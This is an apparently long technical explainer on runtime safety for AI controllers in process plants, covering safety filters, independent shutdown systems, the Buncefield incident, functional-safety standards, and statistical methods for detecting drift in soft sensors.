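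A complicated fallback, such as a model predictive controller, can be difficult to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks made during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that Simplex protects a plant only if the monitor and the fallback run correctly in every control cycle. The original design covers faults in the advanced controller, but an operating system fault that crashes the monitor leaves the plant unprotected. Running the AI on a separate computer removes one way for it to cause such a crash.

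### Making the smallest safe change

A predictive safety filter uses a model of the process to forecast the effect of each action. If the forecast breaks a limit, the filter replaces the action with the closest one that does not. For the column's steam flow *u*, the filter solves:

minimise (*u* − *u*_AI)², subject to predicted impurity(*u*) + 2 × 0.05 ≤ 1.0

The AI's rejected request was 9.6 t/h, with a predicted impurity of 0.92%. Suppose the process model predicts 0.90% at 9.7 t/h. That just meets the condition, so the filter sends 9.7 t/h. The plant then keeps half of the steam saving that an outright rejection would have lost.

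*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines the ideal safety filter as one that intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can be kept safe. Engineers seldom know that set exactly for a real plant, so they have to make its filter more cautious.

Filters are particularly useful with reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), limits in process plants typically must hold at every step, both during and after training. Standard methods mostly satisfy limits on average, and only after training.

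Wang, Cao and colleagues compared two ways to keep a controller within limits in a simulated data centre, where the air temperature had to stay below 32°C. The first, reward shaping, subtracted points during training after each violation. Under some settings, the resulting controller broke the limit more than 1,000 times over 50 simulated days, at times by more than 15°C. Their own method first taught the controller to imitate a conventional one, then filtered its actions. They report that this reduced violations by 94.5% to 99% compared with reward shaping, but did not eliminate them. Total power use was 18% to 26.6% lower than with conventional control.

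The filter's forecasts depend on its process model, which can be inaccurate if it is trained only on records of safe operation. Wang, Cao and colleagues trained a neural network on data from a conventional controller that had kept the temperature safe. The network predicted poorly in unsafe conditions, where the filter's forecasts matter most, because its training data contained no examples of them. A network trained on random actions, including unsafe ones, had an average error below 0.5°C, but data centre operators would not want to collect such data. The researchers instead used heat-balance equations, which they could fit to safe data and still apply outside the range of that data.

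Hobbs and colleagues state that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the plant differs significantly from that model. If the column's model had the effect of reflux on purity backwards, the filter would approve harmful changes and block useful ones. An engineer can catch that mistake with a step test before relying on the filter.

A filter can enforce limits for reasons other than safety. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts a learned controller's actions on a heat pump to meet constraints set to benefit the electricity grid.

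### A language model checked by rules

In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a validator to check the actions of a small language model that controlled the temperature of a simulated room. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a computer at the plant. At each step it chose one of five actions: strong cooling, cooling, nothing, heating or strong heating. The validator worked out which action a fixed set of expert rules would choose and marked any other action as unsafe. A second copy of the model, trained to give hints, then helped the first try again without revealing the answer. If the first model still failed after a set number of attempts, the system returned the action chosen by the rules.

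In 30 simulations of 500 steps each, with random starting temperatures, targets and weather, the language model agreed with the rules on an average of 91.5% of steps, ranging from 86.3% to 100% across simulations. Without the special training, it agreed on only 39.5%, even with hints. In a separate test on 1,500 samples, it took an average of 3.84 seconds per decision. That is fast enough to control a room's temperature or to handle the column's five-minute requests, but far too slow for a PID loop that moves a valve several times a second.

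I would not treat the 91.5% as evidence that the language model is safe to use. As published, the algorithm's loop returns only actions that the rules would have chosen, so the rules provide all the safety. The rules could also have controlled the room alone, with full agreement and no delay. Wang, Liu and colleagues hope that such a model will let plants change their control policies through written instructions, but in this experiment somebody had to write the rules first.

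A more useful validator would accept any safe action. In another test, the researchers renamed the label for heating power. Agreement with the rules fell to 74.1%, yet the temperature stayed in range on 95% of steps, so many of the actions that differed from the rules were evidently harmless. The researchers plan to replace the rules with a predictive simulation of the process and to test the loop with real hardware, where sensor noise and uneven delays would matter.

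### Why the shutdown system must be separate

All of these checks can fail, so a dangerous process also needs a safety instrumented system that shares neither sensors nor logic with the AI. Suppose the column's pressure sensor reads too low. An AI that uses the reading may add steam because there seems to be room for more. If the shutdown system uses the same sensor, it receives the same low reading, so the fault that led the AI to add steam also keeps the shutdown system from cutting it.

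If the AI's limits and the emergency shutdown run on the same computer, a crash or a faulty software update can disable both. Engineers may also want to update the AI every month, while shutdown logic should change rarely and only after thorough review.

A hypothetical example shows how much protection can be lost when the control and shutdown systems share a sensor. Suppose the column's controls let the pressure reach a dangerous level once in 10 years, and the shutdown system fails one time in 100 when it is needed. If these failures are independent, both systems fail together about once in 1,000 years. But suppose one in ten of the dangerous episodes starts with a fault in the shared sensor, which always disables the shutdown system too. Both systems then fail together about once in 90 years.

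The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005 shows how several layers of protection can fail together, although it did not involve AI. *Buncefield*, an account of the causes by the British regulator, the COMAH Competent Authority, describes a petrol tank with a level gauge and a separate high-level switch. The gauge fed the control-room display and three alarms. The switch was meant to sound a final alarm and close the valves automatically.

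The tank began to fill at 18:50 on 10 December. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, and the displayed level stopped rising while petrol continued to flow in. All three alarms depended on that gauge, so none sounded. The staff usually relied on the alarms to know when a tank was nearly full. The separate switch did not work either, and at 05:37 petrol began to spill from the roof. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, just after 06:01. Over 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire lasted five days.

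The three alarms gave little more protection than one, because they all relied on the same gauge and none sounded when it stuck. A soft sensor that relied on that gauge would also have been wrong. A check that compared the level with the incoming flow could have exposed the fault, because the level reading stayed the same while the pipeline delivered 550 cubic metres per hour. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm for this kind of mismatch.

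The high-level switch had its own sensor, but it also needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers thought the padlock only prevented tampering and left it off, so the switch could be inoperable after a routine test. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and nobody had found the cause. The COMAH Competent Authority notes that the problems with each device made the site depend more on the other. The screens also showed an emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several supervisors did not know it didn't work.

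Courts convicted five companies over the Buncefield incident and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield* reports that the investigators recommended independent, automatic overfill protection so that safety would not depend on an operator answering an alarm. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* adds that a site should determine how reliable the protection needs to be before installing it.

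### What the safety standards allow

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level, a measure of how reliable they must be, with 1 the lowest. IEC 61511 is the related standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, so it matters most for the column's pressure shutdown. After Buncefield, the investigators favoured fail-safe level sensors certified under IEC 61511 for safety integrity levels 2 and 3.

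Neither standard was written with machine learning in mind. The main international guidance on AI in functional safety is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It says that established safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The report gives an example classification that begins with the role the AI plays.

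| Usage level | Role of the AI | What it could mean for the column |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where automated decisions are possible | The AI decides when to cut the steam |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | The AI diagnoses faults in the shutdown system |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | The AI helps engineers to design the shutdown logic |
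| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The AI changes the steam flow, and so how often the pressure nears its limit |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | The AI forecasts next month's steam bill |

The second part of the classification is based on how well engineers can show that the technology is safe. Existing standards are sufficient for class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for class III when the report appeared. Deep learning models are more likely to be in class II or III.

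An AI that sets the column's steam is probably at level C, because TR 5469's examples of that level include an AI that changes the demands on a safety system. At level C, TR 5469 offers no adequate methods for class III AI and allows learning only during development. At level D, the plant can use AI of any class, including AI that keeps learning in operation, as long as separation and control of its behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function. Strict steam limits and an independent shutdown system would help a plant argue that its AI is at level D.

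The third edition of IEC 61508 will deal with AI directly. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software, covers class II software only in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and does not include class III software. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the new edition as expected in early 2027.

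TS 22440 is meant to turn the guidance into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body, says that the first part will cover both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled systems. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. For now, it is easier for a chemical plant to let the AI control the process within limits and keep it out of the shutdown system.

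### The cost of limits

Tight limits reject good actions as well as bad ones. The column's AI could not cut the steam to 9.6 t/h, although the product would have met the specification about 94.5% of the time. The rule effectively lowers the limit from 1.0% to a predicted 0.90%, and the plant pays for the extra steam. A more accurate prediction would reduce that cost. If the uncertainty fell from 0.05 to 0.025 percentage points, the plant could run at a predicted 0.95% with the same risk.

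Rate limits can also delay an urgent correction. Suppose a new feed makes the impurity jump, and the column needs another 1.0 t/h of steam. If the limit is 0.2 t/h every five minutes, the increase takes five steps, and the last comes 20 minutes after the first. Engineers could allow faster increases than decreases, since more steam makes the product purer, but more steam can also raise the pressure.

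TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict an AI so much that it merely imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for having the AI. The validator around the small language model is an extreme case, because it accepted only the action that the rules had already chosen. Some designs try to avoid unnecessary switches to the fallback by letting the trusted controller pass information to the advanced one. *Synergistic Simplex* cites Neural Simplex as an earlier system that does this.

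Limits can improve performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a safety filter on a vehicle during an 18-second controlled skid. With the filter, the learned planner's average heading error was 41.7% smaller than without it, and its average sideways deviation from the path was 26.0% smaller. Its typical speed error rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.48 metres per second. The filter helped because the actions it blocked would have taken the vehicle off course. In a chemical plant, the benefit would depend on how often the AI made comparable mistakes.

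An action can also pass every check and still be wrong. If the AI holds the steam flow at 10.6 t/h when 9.8 t/h would be enough, the product is pure, the pressure is safe and no limit is exceeded, but the plant wastes about 19 tonnes of steam a day.

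## Detecting wrong predictions automatically

The checks on the column's steam setpoint let harmful requests through when the soft sensor reads too low, so the plant also needs to check the soft sensor itself. The most direct evidence of an error is the residual between a laboratory result and the soft sensor's estimate, but the column gets only three laboratory results a day. Between results, the plant has to rely on indirect signs that an estimate is wrong.

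### Matching a late result to the right prediction

A laboratory result describes the product at the time of sampling, which may be hours before the result arrives. In an example with invented figures, the operator takes a sample at 08:00, when the soft sensor estimates 0.90%. The laboratory reports 0.98% at 10:30, so the residual, calculated from the 08:00 estimate, is +0.08 percentage points. By 10:30 the operator has raised the reflux and the estimate has fallen to 0.82%. A program that used the 10:30 estimate would calculate a residual of +0.16, more than three times the usual error, and flag a normally working soft sensor as faulty.

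*Data Quality Over Quantity* describes a common solution. The operator flips a switch in the control system when taking the sample, and the system uses the recorded time to find the matching estimate. (The paper subtracts in the opposite order, so its positive residuals mean that the estimate was too high.)

The recorded time can still be wrong. Product may sit in a long sampling pipe, the operator may flip the switch late, or the clocks of two vendors' systems may be out of sync. These errors have little effect while the process is steady. But the column's impurity can rise by up to 0.02 points per minute, so a five-minute timing error can add 0.10 points to the residual.

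Laboratories also make mistakes, and their instruments drift. *Data Quality Over Quantity* describes an arrangement in which the operator can reject an implausible result before the system uses it. A fully automated loop needs a rule to do this. If someone mistyped 0.98%, a simple range check would reject 9.8% but accept 0.89%.

### Shewhart charts

A Shewhart chart plots each residual and raises an alarm when one falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations (three sigma) from the normal average. With *r* for the residual and an average of zero, the column's rule is:

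alarm if |*r*| > 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 percentage points

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a healthy soft sensor breaks this rule on 0.27% of samples. That is one false alarm every 370 samples on average, or about three a year.

The chart catches large errors quickly. If the soft sensor suddenly starts to read 0.15 points too low, half of the residuals exceed the limit and the alarm takes two samples on average. A lasting error of 0.05 points moves the average residual to only +0.05, so most residuals stay well inside the limits and the chart takes about 44 samples to raise an alarm, which is more than two weeks at three samples a day.

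### Adding up small errors with CUSUM

The Shewhart chart is slow because it judges each residual alone. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up evidence from successive residuals. The program first divides each residual by the standard deviation, so *z* = *r* / 0.05. It then updates two sums:

*U*ᵢ = max(0, *U*ᵢ₋₁ + *z*ᵢ − *k*)

*L*ᵢ = max(0, *L*ᵢ₋₁ − *z*ᵢ − *k*)

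*U* grows when the soft sensor reads too low, and *L* grows when it reads too high. The alarm sounds when either exceeds a limit *h*. The program subtracts *k* at every step so that ordinary scatter pulls the sums back towards zero, and the formula stops them from going negative. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university course slides, explains that *k* should be half the shift that the engineers want to detect. No other chart with the same rate of false alarms detects a shift of that size faster on average. To detect a lasting error of one standard deviation, *k* is therefore 0.5.

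The following table uses invented residuals from a soft sensor that has started to read about 0.05 points too low, with *h* = 4.

| Sample | Residual (points) | *z* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.08 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | +0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | +0.10 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | +0.04 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | −0.01 | −0.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 | +0.09 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 7 | +0.06 | 1.2 | 4.1 (alarm) |

No residual comes near the Shewhart limit of 0.15. The CUSUM also helps engineers find the cause. *U* was last at zero just before sample 1, which suggests the error began at about that time, so they can look for a feed change or a repair then. The average of the seven residuals, +0.054, estimates the size of the error.

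The next table compares average detection times. The CUSUM figures for *h* = 4 come from *XCHART Statement*, documentation from the software company SAS Institute. The others come from *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online textbook. The conversions to days and hours assume one sample every eight hours and leave out the laboratory's delay.

| Lasting error | Three-sigma Shewhart chart | CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 4 | CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 |
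|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 samples (123 days) | 168 samples (56 days) | 465 samples (155 days) |
| 0.025 points | 155 samples (52 days) | 27 samples (9 days) | 38 samples (13 days) |
| 0.05 points | 44 samples (15 days) | 8.4 samples (67 hours) | 10.4 samples (83 hours) |
| 0.10 points | 6.3 samples (50 hours) | 3.3 samples (27 hours) | 4.0 samples (32 hours) |
| 0.15 points | 2.0 samples (16 hours) | 2.2 samples (18 hours) | 2.6 samples (21 hours) |

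With *h* = 4, the CUSUM detects a one-standard-deviation error about five times as fast as the Shewhart chart, but it gives more than twice as many false alarms. The comparison is fairer at *h* = 5, where the CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and still detects the error about four times as fast. For one soft sensor, the six or seven false alarms a year at *h* = 4 are tolerable. A plant with 50 soft sensors would have almost one a day, and operators who get many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

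Many plants could reasonably run both charts, since the Shewhart chart detects very large errors slightly faster. Engineers can also make the CUSUM more sensitive after a repair by starting both sums at *h*/2 instead of zero. According to the textbook, with *h* = 5 this cuts the average detection time for a one-standard-deviation error from 10.4 samples to 6.35 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

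### When the averages are too optimistic

These detection times assume that the error appears suddenly and then stays the same size. Real drift may take weeks to reach 0.05 points, and the CUSUM accumulates little evidence while the error is still small.

They also assume that successive residuals are independent. If a batch of unusual feed lasts a day and makes the soft sensor read low throughout, three residuals in a row will be too high for the same reason. In an example from Bourazas, a one-sided CUSUM is designed to give one false alarm every 200 samples on average, but it gives one every 38 when each deviation carries over half of the previous one. On the column, that would shorten the average gap between false alarms from 67 days to 13. The standard remedy is to model how each residual depends on earlier ones during normal operation and to chart only the part that the model does not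 predict.

More frequent sampling also helps if the errors are independent. Sampling every two hours would cut the 67 hours to about 17. That is still far longer than the 12 minutes in which a bad reflux setting can send off-specification product to the sales tank. Faster detection requires checks that work without the laboratory.

### Distance from the training data

One such check compares the column's current readings with those in the soft sensor's training data. If they look very different, there is reason to trust the estimate less, even before anyone knows the true impurity.

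Separate limits on each reading miss unusual combinations. Principal component analysis (PCA) deals with this by finding the main patterns in which readings normally vary together. For example, two thermometers on neighbouring trays usually rise and fall at the same time. PCA describes each new set of readings as a combination of these patterns plus a remainder, and two statistics measure how unusual each part is:

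*T*² = *t*₁²/λ₁ + *t*₂²/λ₂ + …

SPE = *e*₁² + *e*₂² + …

Each *t* is the strength of one pattern in the new readings, and λ is the variance of that strength in normal operation. Each *e* is the part of one reading that the patterns do not explain. Hotelling's *T*² therefore measures how far the process has moved along familiar patterns, and the squared prediction error (SPE) measures how much the readings deviate from those patterns. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) calls the SPE *Q* and describes it as an indicator of new events that disrupt the known correlations.

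In an invented example, the readings of two thermometers each have a standard deviation of 1°C, their correlation is 0.96, and PCA keeps only the pattern they share.

| New readings | *T*² (normal average 1) | SPE (normal average 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| Both 4°C above normal | 16.3 | 0 |
| One 1.5°C above normal, the other 1.5°C below | 0 | 4.5 |

In the second row, neither temperature is unusual by itself. The SPE is more than 100 times its normal average because the temperatures moved in opposite directions, which should not happen on neighbouring trays. A faulty thermometer is a likely cause.

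*T*² is harder to interpret because it also rises when the plant deliberately changes its production rate. *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) notes that engineers usually detect faults with SPE for this reason. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) recommends using *T*² and SPE together. In *OperAItor* (2026), Vyas and Mercangöz use PCA monitoring to detect faults in a simulated reactor and distillation column. Language-model agents then diagnose the faults and propose actions.

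The column's program can run these checks every minute, which creates many chances for false alarms. If normal operation exceeds the limit 1% of the time, a healthy column will exceed it about 14 times a day. Raising an alarm only after several checks in a row exceed the limit prevents many of these false alarms but delays the real ones.

Smoothing the readings has a similar drawback. In Saad Saoud's simulated building, a controller that used the median of the last three valid readings made different decisions from the reference controller 6.31% of the time, compared with 2.59% without smoothing. The median probably lagged behind real changes in carbon dioxide.

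Both statistics miss errors that leave the inputs looking normal. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a change in the inputs (data drift) from a change in how the inputs relate to the result (concept drift). If a new contaminant raises the column's impurity without affecting any temperature, pressure or flow, *T*² and SPE stay low even though the soft sensor is wrong. Conversely, a model may remain accurate in conditions absent from its training data, so a high *T*² justifies taking an extra sample but doesn't prove an error.

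### Disagreement among models

Engineers can train several models for the same task and compare their estimates. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) uses a group of neural networks, known as a deep ensemble, to gauge the uncertainty that comes from gaps in what a model has learned. The networks' estimates tend to be similar where training data are plentiful, but can diverge in unfamiliar conditions because training has not constrained them there. On the column, five models might normally estimate the impurity at 0.88% to 0.92%, but at 0.80% to 1.01% when a new supplier's feed arrives (invented figures).

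Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. For example, *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) compared several advanced soft sensors with a simpler reference model on data from a refinery's cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Near the end of the test period, operating conditions appeared to change considerably, and all the advanced models drifted away from the measurements. The reference model, which used only three inputs, still performed well.

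Judged on accuracy alone, the reference model would not have been worth keeping. Over 50 random splits of the data, its typical error was 0.121, while the others ranged from 0.104 to 0.110. But when conditions changed, it must have disagreed with the advanced models, and that disagreement would have been visible without a laboratory. For the column, a simple model based on a few temperatures may therefore be a better check than a sixth neural network.

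### Redundant sensors and mass balances

Two thermometers at the same point should agree. If they differ by 3°C, one of them is probably wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. With three, the plant can use the middle reading and ignore a single faulty one. All three can still be wrong together if a technician calibrated them against the same bad reference. *Data Quality Over Quantity* warns that giving a model a redundant input adds another point of failure. A spare thermometer is often more useful as a check on the soft sensor's inputs than as one of them.

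A mass balance checks different instruments against each other. When the column's liquid levels are steady, as much material must leave as enters. In an invented example, the feed meter reads 20.0 tonnes per hour (t/h), while the outlet meters read 8.0 t/h for the top product and 11.2 t/h for the bottom product, which leaves 0.8 t/h missing. If each meter has a standard error of 1% of its reading and the errors are independent, the standard error of the balance is about 0.24 t/h. The missing amount is more than three times that, which points to a faulty meter or a leak.

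The same balance cannot detect the soft sensor's drift, because an error of 0.05 percentage points in the top product amounts to only 4 kilograms of impurity per hour, and the balance is uncertain by about 240 kilograms per hour. Redundant instruments and balances can confirm that the model's inputs are sound, but a model that is drifting can still produce a wrong estimate from them.

### Conformal prediction intervals

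An estimate of 0.90% is more useful if the operator also knows how wrong it could be. Conformal prediction adds an interval to the output of any model without assuming that the errors are normally distributed. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) credits the method to Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer and applies it to control charts.

To calculate a 90% interval, the engineers keep 99 laboratory results out of the soft sensor's training data. They take the absolute value of each result's residual and sort the 99 values from smallest to largest. If the 90th value is 0.08 percentage points (an invented figure), every new estimate gets an interval of plus or minus 0.08 points, so an estimate of 0.90% has an interval of 0.82% to 0.98%.

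The guarantee follows from how the errors rank. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the smallest 90 is at least 90%. The guarantee applies to the average over all predictions, so coverage (the share of true values that fall inside their intervals) can be higher than 90% in easy conditions and lower in difficult ones.

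This argument fails under drift because new errors no longer come from the same conditions as the old ones. If the column's soft sensor starts to read 0.05 points too low and its errors are otherwise normal, coverage falls from about 90% to about 72%. The operator still sees a reassuring plus or minus 0.08, because the interval's width depends on the old residuals. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) found that intervals for air pollution based on cheap sensors lost substantial coverage when moved from spring to autumn or from one year to the next, even with methods designed to adapt to new conditions.

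Engineers can detect the loss by counting how many true values fall outside their intervals. *Out-of-Sample Hydrocarbon Production Forecasting* (2025) tests its oil production forecasts this way, where about 5% of values should fall outside a 95% interval. For the column, about 3 of the last 30 results should fall outside the 90% intervals, but the 0.05-point drift would raise that to 8 or 9 on average. Those 30 results take ten days to collect. The CUSUM is usually faster because it uses the size and direction of each residual, while the count records only whether the result fell outside the interval.

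### A test on five years of factory data

Gao and colleagues, all Merck employees, tested conformal intervals on about 1,200 batches of a chemical product used in semiconductor manufacturing. Their model predicted a batch's quality from the properties of its raw materials before production began. During the five years of data, a supplier moved production to another site, which abruptly changed those properties.

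The model's single estimates identified only 1.9% of the batches that fell outside the plant's control limits. Treating any 90% conformal interval that crossed a limit as a warning raised that share to over 80%.

The rise from 1.9% to over 80% is a real improvement, but it makes the intervals sound better than they are, because a system that warned about every batch would catch 100% of the bad ones. The intervals were typically about half as wide as the range between the control limits. If an interval of that width is centred on the estimate, only estimates in the middle half of the range avoid a warning. Some good batches must therefore also get one, and a plant considering the method would need to know how many.

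The intervals were also least reliable near the control limits, where they mattered most to the plant. Coverage exceeded 90% near the middle of the range but fell below 90% near the limits, especially the upper one. The researchers think the most likely reason is that unmeasured variables were affecting the extreme batches. Conformal prediction can measure the resulting errors but cannot supply the missing information.

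Coverage also fell when the researchers left the model unchanged as conditions drifted. It approached 90% again when they retrained the model every five batches. They chose a fixed schedule partly because a detector based on poor predictions can trigger retraining only after those predictions have occurred.

### How a control loop hides the error

A controller that acts on the soft sensor can make a wrong estimate look normal, as the PID loop did with the waterlogged float. The estimate equals the true impurity plus the soft sensor's bias, and the controller holds the estimate at its target. In steady operation, therefore:

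true impurity = target − bias

If the soft sensor reads 0.05 percentage points too low (a bias of −0.05) and the target is 0.90%, the product's true impurity settles at 0.95%. Better tuning of the controller does not reduce this error.

| | Reflux held constant | Controller holds the estimate at 0.90% |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after the drift | 0.85% | 0.90% |
| True impurity after the drift | 0.90% | 0.95% |
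| Visible change | The estimate falls | The reflux falls |
| Laboratory residual | +0.05 | +0.05 |

A wrong prediction affects only the display unless a controller acts on it. The controller then makes the display look right but the product worse. An operator in advisory mode who accepts every recommended reflux setting closes the same loop by hand, with the same result.

*Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues, 2026) simulates this effect in an electrolyzer, which uses electric current to make hydrogen from water. After 30 seconds, the current sensor starts reading 2 amperes too high. The controller brings the measured current back to its target, which leaves the true current 2 amperes too low and reduces hydrogen production.

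The researchers detected the sensor fault from the controller's output. In steady operation at a given supply voltage, each output should produce a certain current, so a difference between the expected and measured current revealed the sensor error. Subtracting the estimated error from the measurement returned the true current to its target. The method also worked when the supply voltage varied, but the researchers applied it only in steady operation and have not yet tried it on real equipment. Ageing of the electrolyser could also change the relation between output and current, and the method might wrongly flag that change as a sensor fault.

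The equivalent check on the column compares the reflux with its normal flow for the current feed. When the soft sensor reads low, the controller cuts the reflux and the column uses less steam, so managers may mistake the lower steam bill for an improvement. A drift that cuts the reflux by 2% would also be hard to see if ordinary feed changes move it by 5% (invented figures). *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) explains more generally that faults are harder to detect in a closed loop because feedback reduces their visible effect.

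Lawrence and colleagues describe a trial period in which engineers monitor a soft sensor before using it as the measuring device in a control loop. The trial is a good time to find errors because the estimate can still move freely. Engineers who learn to watch the estimate for drift during the trial need a different check afterwards, because the controller will hold the estimate steady.

The laboratory residual remains a reliable check because it is +0.05 with or without the controller. The laboratory value alone is less useful, since 0.95% is still within the customer's limit and raises no alarm.

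Automatic correction can hide a drift by shrinking the residuals. *Data Quality Over Quantity* describes a scheme in which the control system uses each accepted laboratory result to correct later estimates, usually with a filter that makes the change gradual. Suppose each result removes 30% of the remaining error. A sudden 0.05-point drift then leaves average residuals of 0.05, 0.035 and 0.025 in the corrected estimates, which add only about 0.7 to a CUSUM that raises an alarm at 4. The correction protects the product, but the chart probably never reveals the failing thermometer that caused the drift. Engineers can avoid this by charting the residuals of the uncorrected estimates.

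### Comparing the methods

The delays in this table apply to the invented column. "Minutes" means minutes after the fault becomes large enough to stand out from normal variation.

| Method | What it needs | What it catches | How fast | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart of residuals | Laboratory results matched to the sampling time | Large errors | 16 hours for 0.15 points; 15 days for 0.05 | Small lasting errors, for weeks |
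| CUSUM of residuals (*h* = 4) | The same, with roughly independent errors | Small lasting errors | 67 hours for 0.05 points | Brief errors between samples |
| *T*² and SPE | Readings from normal operation | Unfamiliar conditions and broken correlations | Minutes | Changes in impurity that leave the readings normal |
| Model disagreement | Several models, preferably of different kinds | Conditions where the training data give little guidance | Minutes | Errors that all the models share |
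| Redundant sensors | Extra instruments at the same point | A single faulty instrument | Minutes | Shared calibration errors; a wrong model with correct inputs |
| Mass balance | Accurate flow meters and steady levels | Faulty flow meters and leaks | Minutes to hours | Small errors in composition |
| Conformal interval | About 100 laboratory results from current conditions | Estimates too close to a limit | With each estimate | Drift since the last calibration |
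| Controller output compared with its normal value | A record or model of normal control moves | Sensor bias that the control loop hides | Minutes to days, depending on its size | Bias smaller than the usual variation in control moves |

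## How operators notice AI errors and why they miss them

The automatic checks on the column can use only the data that reach the control system, so an error that leaves every reading normal can go undetected until laboratory results reveal it. An operator may catch it sooner, because people in a plant also notice things that no instrument records.

### Information the model lacks

Field operators walk round the plant and report to the control room by radio. They can hear a pump rattle as vapour bubbles collapse inside it, smell a leaking joint, or notice that a pipe is cold when it should be hot. A soft sensor receives none of this information unless the plant has installed a microphone or gas detector and engineers have trained the model on its signal.

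Operators also know about work in progress. Suppose a technician is recalibrating a thermometer near the top of the column, and it reads 4°C too low for half an hour. A lower temperature there normally means purer product, so the soft sensor's impurity estimate falls from 0.90% to 0.78% and the AI cuts the reflux to save steam (invented figures). An automatic check would probably flag the thermometer because its readings no longer match those of nearby thermometers, but it could not identify the cause. The operator who signed the work permit that morning knows the cause and when the readings will be valid again.

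A model uses only the inputs that engineers chose for it, while an operator can look at any instrument in the plant. If the unit that receives the column's product starts to run hot, the product may be off-specification even though the soft sensor's estimate looks fine.

*eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators* (Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap at a pulp mill. The mill treats wood chips with heat and chemicals to remove lignin, which binds the fibres, and an AI model forecasts how much lignin will remain. Moisture in the incoming chips can change the result without appearing in the model's inputs. Adjustments typically take hours to have an effect, so a forecast that leaves out moisture can lead to a long run of poor pulp. For *Intelligent Process Control*, Koskinen, Heikkilä and colleagues interviewed operators at a cardboard factory's wastewater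 plant, where an AI service suggests chemical doses, and also concluded that the system needed to make better use of what the operators knew.

A smell or a hunch is weaker evidence than a measurement, and operators can be wrong about their own plant. On the column, such evidence is often most useful as a reason to take an extra laboratory sample.

### What the display has to show

The operator can connect the recalibration to the wrong estimate only if they know the estimate depends on that thermometer. They cannot learn this from a display that shows only "impurity 0.78%".

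Hashmati and colleagues designed a display with the pulp mill's operators, interviewing five, holding workshops with six and testing a prototype on three others. The workshop operators considered an overview of the model's sensors essential and also liked a forecast graph that they could change. An operator drags a planned action or an outside factor, such as moisture, into the graph, and the model recalculates the forecast, so the operator can see how much the added information matters. The three test users were generally positive, but they worked through imaginary scenarios on a mock-up, so the study does not show whether the display would help operators catch more errors.

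For the column, a useful display would include at least the following.

| Item on the display | Error it could expose |
|---|---|
| The soft sensor's inputs, with instruments under maintenance marked | An estimate that depends on a disconnected thermometer |
| Trends of the estimate and the reflux on one graph | A drift that the controller hides by cutting the reflux |
| The last laboratory result, its sampling time and the residual | An estimate that has moved away from the measurements |
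| The AI's last change and the setpoint before it | A bad move that has just taken effect |
| Total flow in and total flow out, side by side | A level reading that cannot be right |
| A place to enter facts such as "new feed supplier" | A forecast that leaves out something the operator knows |

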